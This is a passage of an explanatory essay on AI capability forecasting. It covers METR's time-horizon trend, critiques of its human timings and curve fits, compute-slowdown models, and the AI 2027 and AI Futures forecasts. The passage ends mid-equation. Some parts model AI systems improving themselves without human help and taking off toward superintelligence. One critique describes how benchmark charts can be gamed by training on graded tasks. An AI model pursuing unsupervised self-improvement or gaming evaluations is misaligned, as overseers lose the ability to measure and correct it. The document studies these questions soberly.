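The panel gave these dates after AI had repeatedly beaten forecasts of its exam results. The breadth of the definition is a better justification for the dates than slow adoption by employers. An exam score is an average over questions, while this definition requires success in every occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. Slow adoption can't justify the dates because the definition only requires the system to be on sale at a reasonable price.

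Mathematics is the clearest case in which it was a mistake to separate exam scores from real ability. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. AI also reached 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

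Mathematics may be unusually favourable to AI. Chollet and his co-organisers argue that AI can reliably automate work when its training data covers the subject well and something can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, but many jobs meet neither. Even in programming, where tests can check the code, a project's maintainers may reject code that passes. In October 2026 Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment yet, as he and most other forecasters had expected. But commercial use grew faster than expected. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

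So the panel was right to treat scores and broad automation as different things, but that alone doesn't justify a date around 2050. Justifying it would require a reason to think that some non-physical occupation will remain unautomated for another quarter of a century. The panel's shorter-term forecasts also suggest that the date may be too late. Experts expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

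The panel's forecasts for transformative AI and AGI also differ. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but many experts seem to expect AI to transform the world before it can do every office job.

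The question's wording adds some noise. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so respondents had to guess what their colleagues would think. Errors in handling this kind of question had already led the Institute to correct its introduction to the panel. The Institute also cannot simply trust the best forecasters' long-range views, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks.

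Another approach is to ask forecasters beforehand what a given test result would mean. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Institute, 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and what the effects on society would be, if AI reached each of several hypothetical results on tests of its ability to do AI research.

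## Task length: METR's time horizon and its doubling trend

An exam score doesn't show how much work an AI could take over. In March 2025, researchers at METR proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. They found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared the resulting chart to Moore's law. They also say the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

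### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, most in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They took 97 from HCAST, a METR collection whose tasks take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems meant to take eight hours each. They wrote the other 66 themselves, because early models such as GPT-2 could only do things that take a person a few seconds. One of these is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Among the longer tasks, a nine-minute one is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

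The researchers then timed people doing the tasks. They hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks. The paper uses over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no usable timing.

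Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to these results:

*P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here *t* is the length of the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Fitting the curve gives *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

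In METR's data, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the fitted curve predicts that it will complete 20% of five-hour tasks, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, since it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

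*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025) uses a simpler curve. It models an agent as having a fixed chance of going wrong in each minute's worth of human work, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds. The logistic curve in the example above puts that point at 17 seconds. The two curves agree at 50% by construction but differ at the high reliability that many employers would want.

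The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons. The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) and the 80% horizon every 204 days. A rough check using only the endpoints gives a similar rate. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, or one every 6.3 months. This is slightly faster than the fitted rate because o3 was above the line.

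The researchers trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, it overestimates every model's horizon, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose this threshold partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would surpass human performance at starting companies and making scientific discoveries. They also reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's background the way a person does. Ngo's argument concerns tasks of every kind, but METR measured mostly software tasks.

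The researchers' central estimate was mid-2029. The 80% range began in mid-2028 and ended in either mid-2030 or mid-2031, as the paper gives both end dates in different places. If growth instead continued at its 2024–2025 pace, the date moved to about 2027, but only seven leading models had come out in that period. The range accounts for noise in the data but not for the researchers' two main worries, that the trend might change and that the results might not carry over to real work.

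METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as on the old suite with the latest models included. On the new suite, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

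Much of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Later, in March 2026, it corrected an error in the curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

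The forecast depends a good deal on the choice of doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167/5), or about 5.1 doublings. The last column of the table shows how much later the date would be if the model's true horizon were ten times shorter, which adds another 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | 167 hours reached in | Delay if the true horizon is ten times shorter |
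|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | August 2028 | 21 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2027 | 14 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | 10 months |

The slow and fast trends give forecast dates 18 months apart, about as much as a tenfold measurement error would add. Anyone extending the line therefore has to choose which past years to project from, and the chart can't show which choice is right.

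### What the number does not mean

Thomas Kwa, one of the main contributors to the 2025 paper, wrote a note in January 2026 about how people had misread it. In the note, which METR published, he stood by the slope of the trend and listed several conclusions he thought the evidence did not support.

A time horizon of five hours refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, not to how long an AI works alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

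A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely delegate the first group, but would have to check all the work if they didn't know which tasks were in it.

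Time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. Using the same method in other domains, METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years at the original rate. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Anyone extrapolating to "AI that can do most jobs" would therefore need a separate trend line for each domain. METR found that horizons in other domains also grew exponentially, so such lines can be drawn.

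METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, an increase that would take two years at the trend's seven-month doubling time. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little sense in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

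He also warned against inferring directly from time horizons how much work AI can automate. Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. An AI that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. It is unclear what a horizon of months or years means, because a three-year human project involves colleagues and a manager's feedback, and METR's tasks don't.

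### The human timings

Any error in the human times affects the horizon, and critics have found several. METR estimated a task's length only from successful attempts, so it left out an attempt that someone abandoned after six hours, even though that attempt shows the task can take longer than six hours. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit and move on to another task. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human participants, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, it gave a horizon of only about an hour and a half.

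*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis, found that counting the failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%. It estimated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and cause the chart to understate recent growth.

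The choice of people whose times set the task lengths matters more. On a few real issues from METR's own code repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, because the staff already knew it. One job took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and fell short of those predicted from the maintainers' times. A time horizon therefore measures tasks by how long they would take a competent newcomer. Using experienced staff's times instead would lower the time horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which is 16 to 29 months of progress at the original rate.

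Missing human timings are a bigger threat to the slope. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in the 2026 suite have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. The gap is worst at the task lengths where the newest models' time horizons fall. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, on tasks with both an estimate and a timing, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the timing.

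Kwa argued that random errors of this kind hardly matter, because the tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000. But his colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that a consistent error in the longest tasks would distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. If the experts had overstated the length of every long task twofold, the newest models would be one doubling too high on the chart and the older ones would be in the right place. The 89-day figure is based on about two years of data, or about eight doublings, so removing one would make the true doubling time roughly 100 days, still much faster than the original trend.

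### Fourteen tasks

In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), shash42 complained that 14 prompts had "ruled AI discourse in 2025". These were the tasks in the original suite that took people between one and four hours, and most of that year's leading models had time horizons in that range. With 14 tasks, solving one more raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. shash42 thought that safety researchers had changed their timelines and research priorities too much because of the chart, and suspected that it had also influenced significant investment.

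The post also argued that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, which resemble some of the tasks. It added that a model's percentage score on HCAST is enough to reproduce the straight line, so the chart is largely an ordinary benchmark score converted into human time. Kwa described the metric similarly, as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people.

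The larger task suite of January 2026 partly answers the complaint about the number of tasks. It cut the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The complaint that companies train towards the test is harder to answer. Kwa accepted that companies can train on any task a program can grade, and that METR would struggle to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

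Defenders of the trend note that it also appears in other benchmarks. A critic who had written about the chart for the publication Transformer replied that these benchmarks share its faults, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmarks as independent confirmation. METR's own check on realism is more helpful. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on the others. However, all the tasks in that check were scored automatically, unlike much real work.

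### Several curves through the same points

METR's researchers fitted an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because it fit models from 2019 to early 2025 better than the alternatives they tried. They rejected an S-curve because they saw no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in the data would greatly change its ceiling. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve whose turning point came when the leading horizon was about two hours. That implies a ceiling of about four hours, because a symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling within months, and later models went far beyond it.

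Curves that bend upward are harder to exclude. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the 2026 suite, fitted four growth curves and found that they matched the data about equally well. One was a plain exponential, two allowed growth to accelerate and the fourth levelled off. The fourth almost never reaches a 50% horizon of a month. For the other three, the table gives the average dates at which they reach a month and 125 years, a length some forecasters have associated with automated coding.

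| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The three curves reach a time horizon of one month at dates up to ten months apart, and a horizon of 125 years at dates up to 31 months apart. The data therefore constrain forecasts about month-long tasks fairly well, but forecasts about very long tasks depend on the forecaster's own expectations. In the comments, Kwa replied that the shapes would fit less well if the analysis included models from 2019 onwards, and guessed that the best fit over the whole period would be an exponential or something slightly faster. The reanalysis added the older models and reached much the same result.

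The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones lower a model's average success more than the easy ones raise it. For Opus 4.5, METR gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about five minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for one of average difficulty. Kwa and the statistician answered that METR's curve already reflects the mix of difficulties, since it uses every task of each length. The statistician's model, which treated tasks with and without human timings separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The post's author then withdrew the description of METR's method but kept the lower estimate. The three analyses thus differed by a factor of about 16 on the 80% horizon, the figure most relevant to practical use.

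### Is a tenfold gain always the same gain?

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They replaced the straight line in METR's logistic formula with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AIs in the data, and fitted its shape to the results. The curve was nearly flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Their model predicted held-out results better than METR's.

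A flat stretch means that a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is then much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in February 2025, so much of the rapid growth between them took place across this easy stretch.

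This weakens the case that the chart shows acceleration from 2023 onwards, but it does not explain the fast growth that followed, all of which took place at horizons above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They objected to assuming that equal multiples represent equal progress, and recommended publishing the difficulty curve with every set of horizons, particularly as test makers add longer tasks.

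### How forecasts of the trend did

The 2025 paper forecast too little progress. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours in November 2025, the original trend implied about 8 hours by April 2026, the trend since 2023 about 10, and the trend since 2024 about 14. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 16 hours from 14, but it is evidence against the original trend, the slowest of the three. Starting from 16 hours, even the original trend reaches a month of work in early 2028, more than a year earlier than the paper's central estimate.

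On January 14, 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". By May, Mythos Preview had come close to the horizon the trend implied for December.

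*METR Time Horizons* calculated after the January revision that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of AI companies' spending on compute. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over within a year while that share is small, but once the share is large, the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The argument is plausible, but the slowdown had not appeared by May 2026, when METR's test became unable to detect one.

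### Running out of hard tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task suite as nearly saturated, only a month after its introduction. When METR added Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few or no tasks, so the horizon is extrapolated from easier ones. A handful of faulty tasks can then change the estimate substantially. METR's page listed no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

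Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human time. People usually make about four attempts at each task, so a single month-long task would take 668 hours, over a quarter of the time people spent on METR's whole original suite. Many of those attempts would probably fail, since fewer than half of the attempts at the longer original tasks succeeded.

METR published a replacement chart, by Kinniment and colleagues, on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. AI was still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check. More of the human times are now estimates, so the doubts about missing timings apply even more to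 the new chart.

The update also covered work that depends on judgment. In one exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded the designs. They considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is an improvement, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a few grades. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expected trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

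This matters for forecasts of transformative AI because most of them depend on automated research, and research includes choosing which questions to pursue. METR can extrapolate performance on tasks that a program can check, but it can only grade performance on the others. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Critics of extrapolation also point to horizons measured on work inside AI companies. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies.

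### If compute grows more slowly

All the extrapolations above assume that the factors that have lengthened time horizons will continue at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues identified slower compute growth as the main factor that could slow the trend, and better agent training and the automation of AI research as factors that could speed it up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the 2025 study that estimated algorithmic progress from two families of open models, presents a formal model of how slower compute growth would affect the trend.

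In the model, effective compute determines the horizon. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute too. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for research keeps growing exponentially. When a company's compute for training and its compute for research grow at the same rate, both parts of effective compute depend on that rate:

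*growth rate of the horizon = k × growth rate of compute*

The constant *k* is estimated from historical data, in which both quantities grew exponentially. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings, while horizons on the seven-month trend doubled 1.7 times a year. Dividing 1.7 by 2.3 gives a *k* of about 0.74.

If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year (1.3 doublings), the rate at which the total power of newly sold AI chips is growing, the horizon's doubling time lengthens from seven months to a little over 12. Going from 16 hours to a month of work would then take about three and a half years instead of two. If the recent 131-day doubling time is the right starting point, it lengthens to about 230 days, and the same increase takes 26 months instead of 15. The study applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute and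 found that slower compute growth could delay long horizons by years.

The record since 2024 does not fit the model well. Horizons began doubling much faster, but the growth of training compute did not speed up to match, which a strictly proportional model cannot explain. Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation, and Kaplan's evidence on the 2026 Claude models supports this. The model can partly account for these gains because it also counts companies' research compute, which has kept growing.

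The model also assumes that research cannot speed up for long without more compute. This rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Someone who expects such a takeoff will therefore reject the model's forecast before looking at the data. If the model is right, the horizon trend should slow when spending on chips slows, even if AI is doing much of the research by then.

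## From time horizons to a date for automated coding: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

METR's researchers extended their trend to a horizon of one month. The AI Futures Project extended it much further, to the point where AI does all the coding at a leading AI company, and from there to superintelligence. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, puts automated coding in early 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year.

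### A date that came before the trend

Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that the team chose 2027 because it was lead author Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when they began writing in early 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he had held that median since December 2022, more than two years before METR published its trend. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that developers mainly needed to train it on those.

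By the time the scenario came out, his median had moved to 2028, but rewriting the story for a later year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland described the timelines and takeoff models as mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

Modelling did change the team's forecasts. In December 2024 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave shorter dates than he expected. Two months later, Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, partly because of another version of the model. But the team used the trend in time horizons to check a date it had already written into the story, which is a weaker role than a reader of *AI 2027* might assume.

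### The time-horizon model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run in 30 copies for every research engineer on its staff, using 5% of its computing power. People would still choose which experiments to run.

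The simpler of their two models started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes. They set the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figure of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and the 2.5 to 3.5 months seen in more recent data.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the threshold by a factor of more than 80. Lifland thought a superhuman coder should be able to do real tasks that take the best engineers about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR timed competent newcomers rather than the best engineers. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. He pointed out that METR's human participants had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's method, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks with a fairly short horizon.

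They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to slowing growth, and Jurkovic's figures were similar. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. After *n* doublings, the elapsed time in months is

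*t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)*

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and *t* approaches 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, in December 2028. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each author's threshold, counting 160 working hours to the month and 2,000 to the year.

| | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
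|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Exponential growth | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

On the exponential curve, the disagreement about the threshold is worth 29 months. On the superexponential curve it is worth eight.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and he counted algorithms as half of all progress. This speedup brought his median for the simpler model forward to August 2027, earlier than any date in his column of the table.

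A programming error caused some of that speedup. The gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, was supposed to grow exponentially. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about nine months too early.

### From the benchmark to the job

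Lifland gave more weight to a second model, which started from the date when AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters then listed the gaps between doing well on those problems and doing the job, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, supplied a separate set of estimates.

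| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
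| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 43 | 33 | 75 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because the estimates have long upper tails and the model shortens the total as AI speeds up research. The model's medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the model, the three gave 2030, 2028 and 2033.

FutureSearch had the shortest estimate for the time horizon and the longest for everything else, so its disagreement with Lifland and Jurkovic had little to do with METR's trend. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz identified work without ready-made feedback as the biggest point of dispute. Developers can train an AI on code because tests check the result. Schwarz argued that for projects that take a person six months, producing training data or checking an AI's attempts could take people nearly as long. He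 also doubted that large codebases were just longer versions of small ones, and expected many agents to have trouble agreeing on who would do what.

Evidence from 2026 supports FutureSearch's view on feedback. Redwood Research found far longer horizons on software tasks with easily checked results, and METR found that AI still did poorly on work that depends on judgment. It is less clear that FutureSearch was right about the date, because AI has crossed the time-horizon gap quickly.

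### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the model's code and argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the choice of curve affects the result more than the data do. In the superexponential version, the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shortens, 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold.

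If the starting horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, 60 billion times shorter, the exponential curve would reach any threshold 13 years later, but the superexponential curve would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold only eight months later. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. If a model is supposed to extrapolate from measurements, its forecast should change more than that when the measurement changes so much.

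The 10% figure was not based on data and, in the first version of the model, had no range of uncertainty. To show how little the data could constrain it, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve, with the shortening rate fitted at 8.4%, and the other accelerated more gently. The curves fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave one of a few months. The critique also compares six ways to continue the trend, none of which titotal endorses.

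| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve | never | never |

The forecasts in the top two rows were too fast, since in August 2026 the AI Futures Project's median dates for automated coding were still at least a year away.

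In another test, running the model backwards implied that help from AI made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of this speedup was 3% to 30%. titotal also found that a graph the team had shared widely as its prediction did not come from the model. The graph's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, and dropped an argument for superexponential growth that titotal had shown was actually evidence against it. They did not concede the main issue, arguing that some very important factors have no data yet and that leaving them out would make a forecast worse. They found titotal's gentler curve less plausible than their own, and noted that the model's probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was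 above 10% even without any built-in acceleration. Lifland later accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

Other readers were divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but says titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's work and describes trying out the code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero.

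The critique shows that accepting METR's data does not commit a reader to a date near 2027. It does not support a late date either, because the same data also fit fast curves. Another year of measurements could not have settled the matter. After 12 months, the exponential curve has gone through 2.7 doublings and the superexponential curve 2.9, so the superexponential horizon is about 21% longer, a difference well within METR's error bars.

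Meanwhile, in May 2025, Lifland had changed the model after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. His median forecast moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the model with gaps. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement in algorithms tends to take more research than the last.

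### The AI Futures Model

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one that tracks effective compute. The new model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder requires, and the model extends the time-horizon trend to find the matching effective compute.

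The simulation then runs in three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more coding, which lets researchers run more experiments until they run short of computing power. The second begins when the Automated Coder arrives. Progress then depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and the stage ends when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. Whether it takes off quickly depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations go from full automation of research to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until companies get more chips.

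With median parameters, the old models gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. The group said the dates differed mostly because the old models had overestimated how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. It also said improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Public reports of the change confused the mode with the median. *AI 2027* had presented 2027 as one of the most likely single years, the mode. Because the forecasts had long tails into later decades, their medians were later than their modes. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian* and other newspapers had compared the old mode with the new median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035.

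Like its predecessors, the new model depends heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. A parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. At 1, all doublings are equally hard, and below 1 they get easier. Changing this parameter can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to about 2050. With a value of 1 and Kokotajlo's estimates for the other parameters, the forecast is 2035.

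The group's main argument for a value below 1 is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend must reach infinity at some point. But METR measures whether an AI succeeds at a task, not whether it does better than a person. An AI could beat everyone at ten-year projects and still fail most of them, so its horizon would be finite. Lifland and Jurkovic made this point themselves in 2025. The argument supports some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when that starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both.

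Thomas Kwa's note for METR, the simplified model with eight parameters, leaves out time horizons for this reason. Its two equations are

*S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)*

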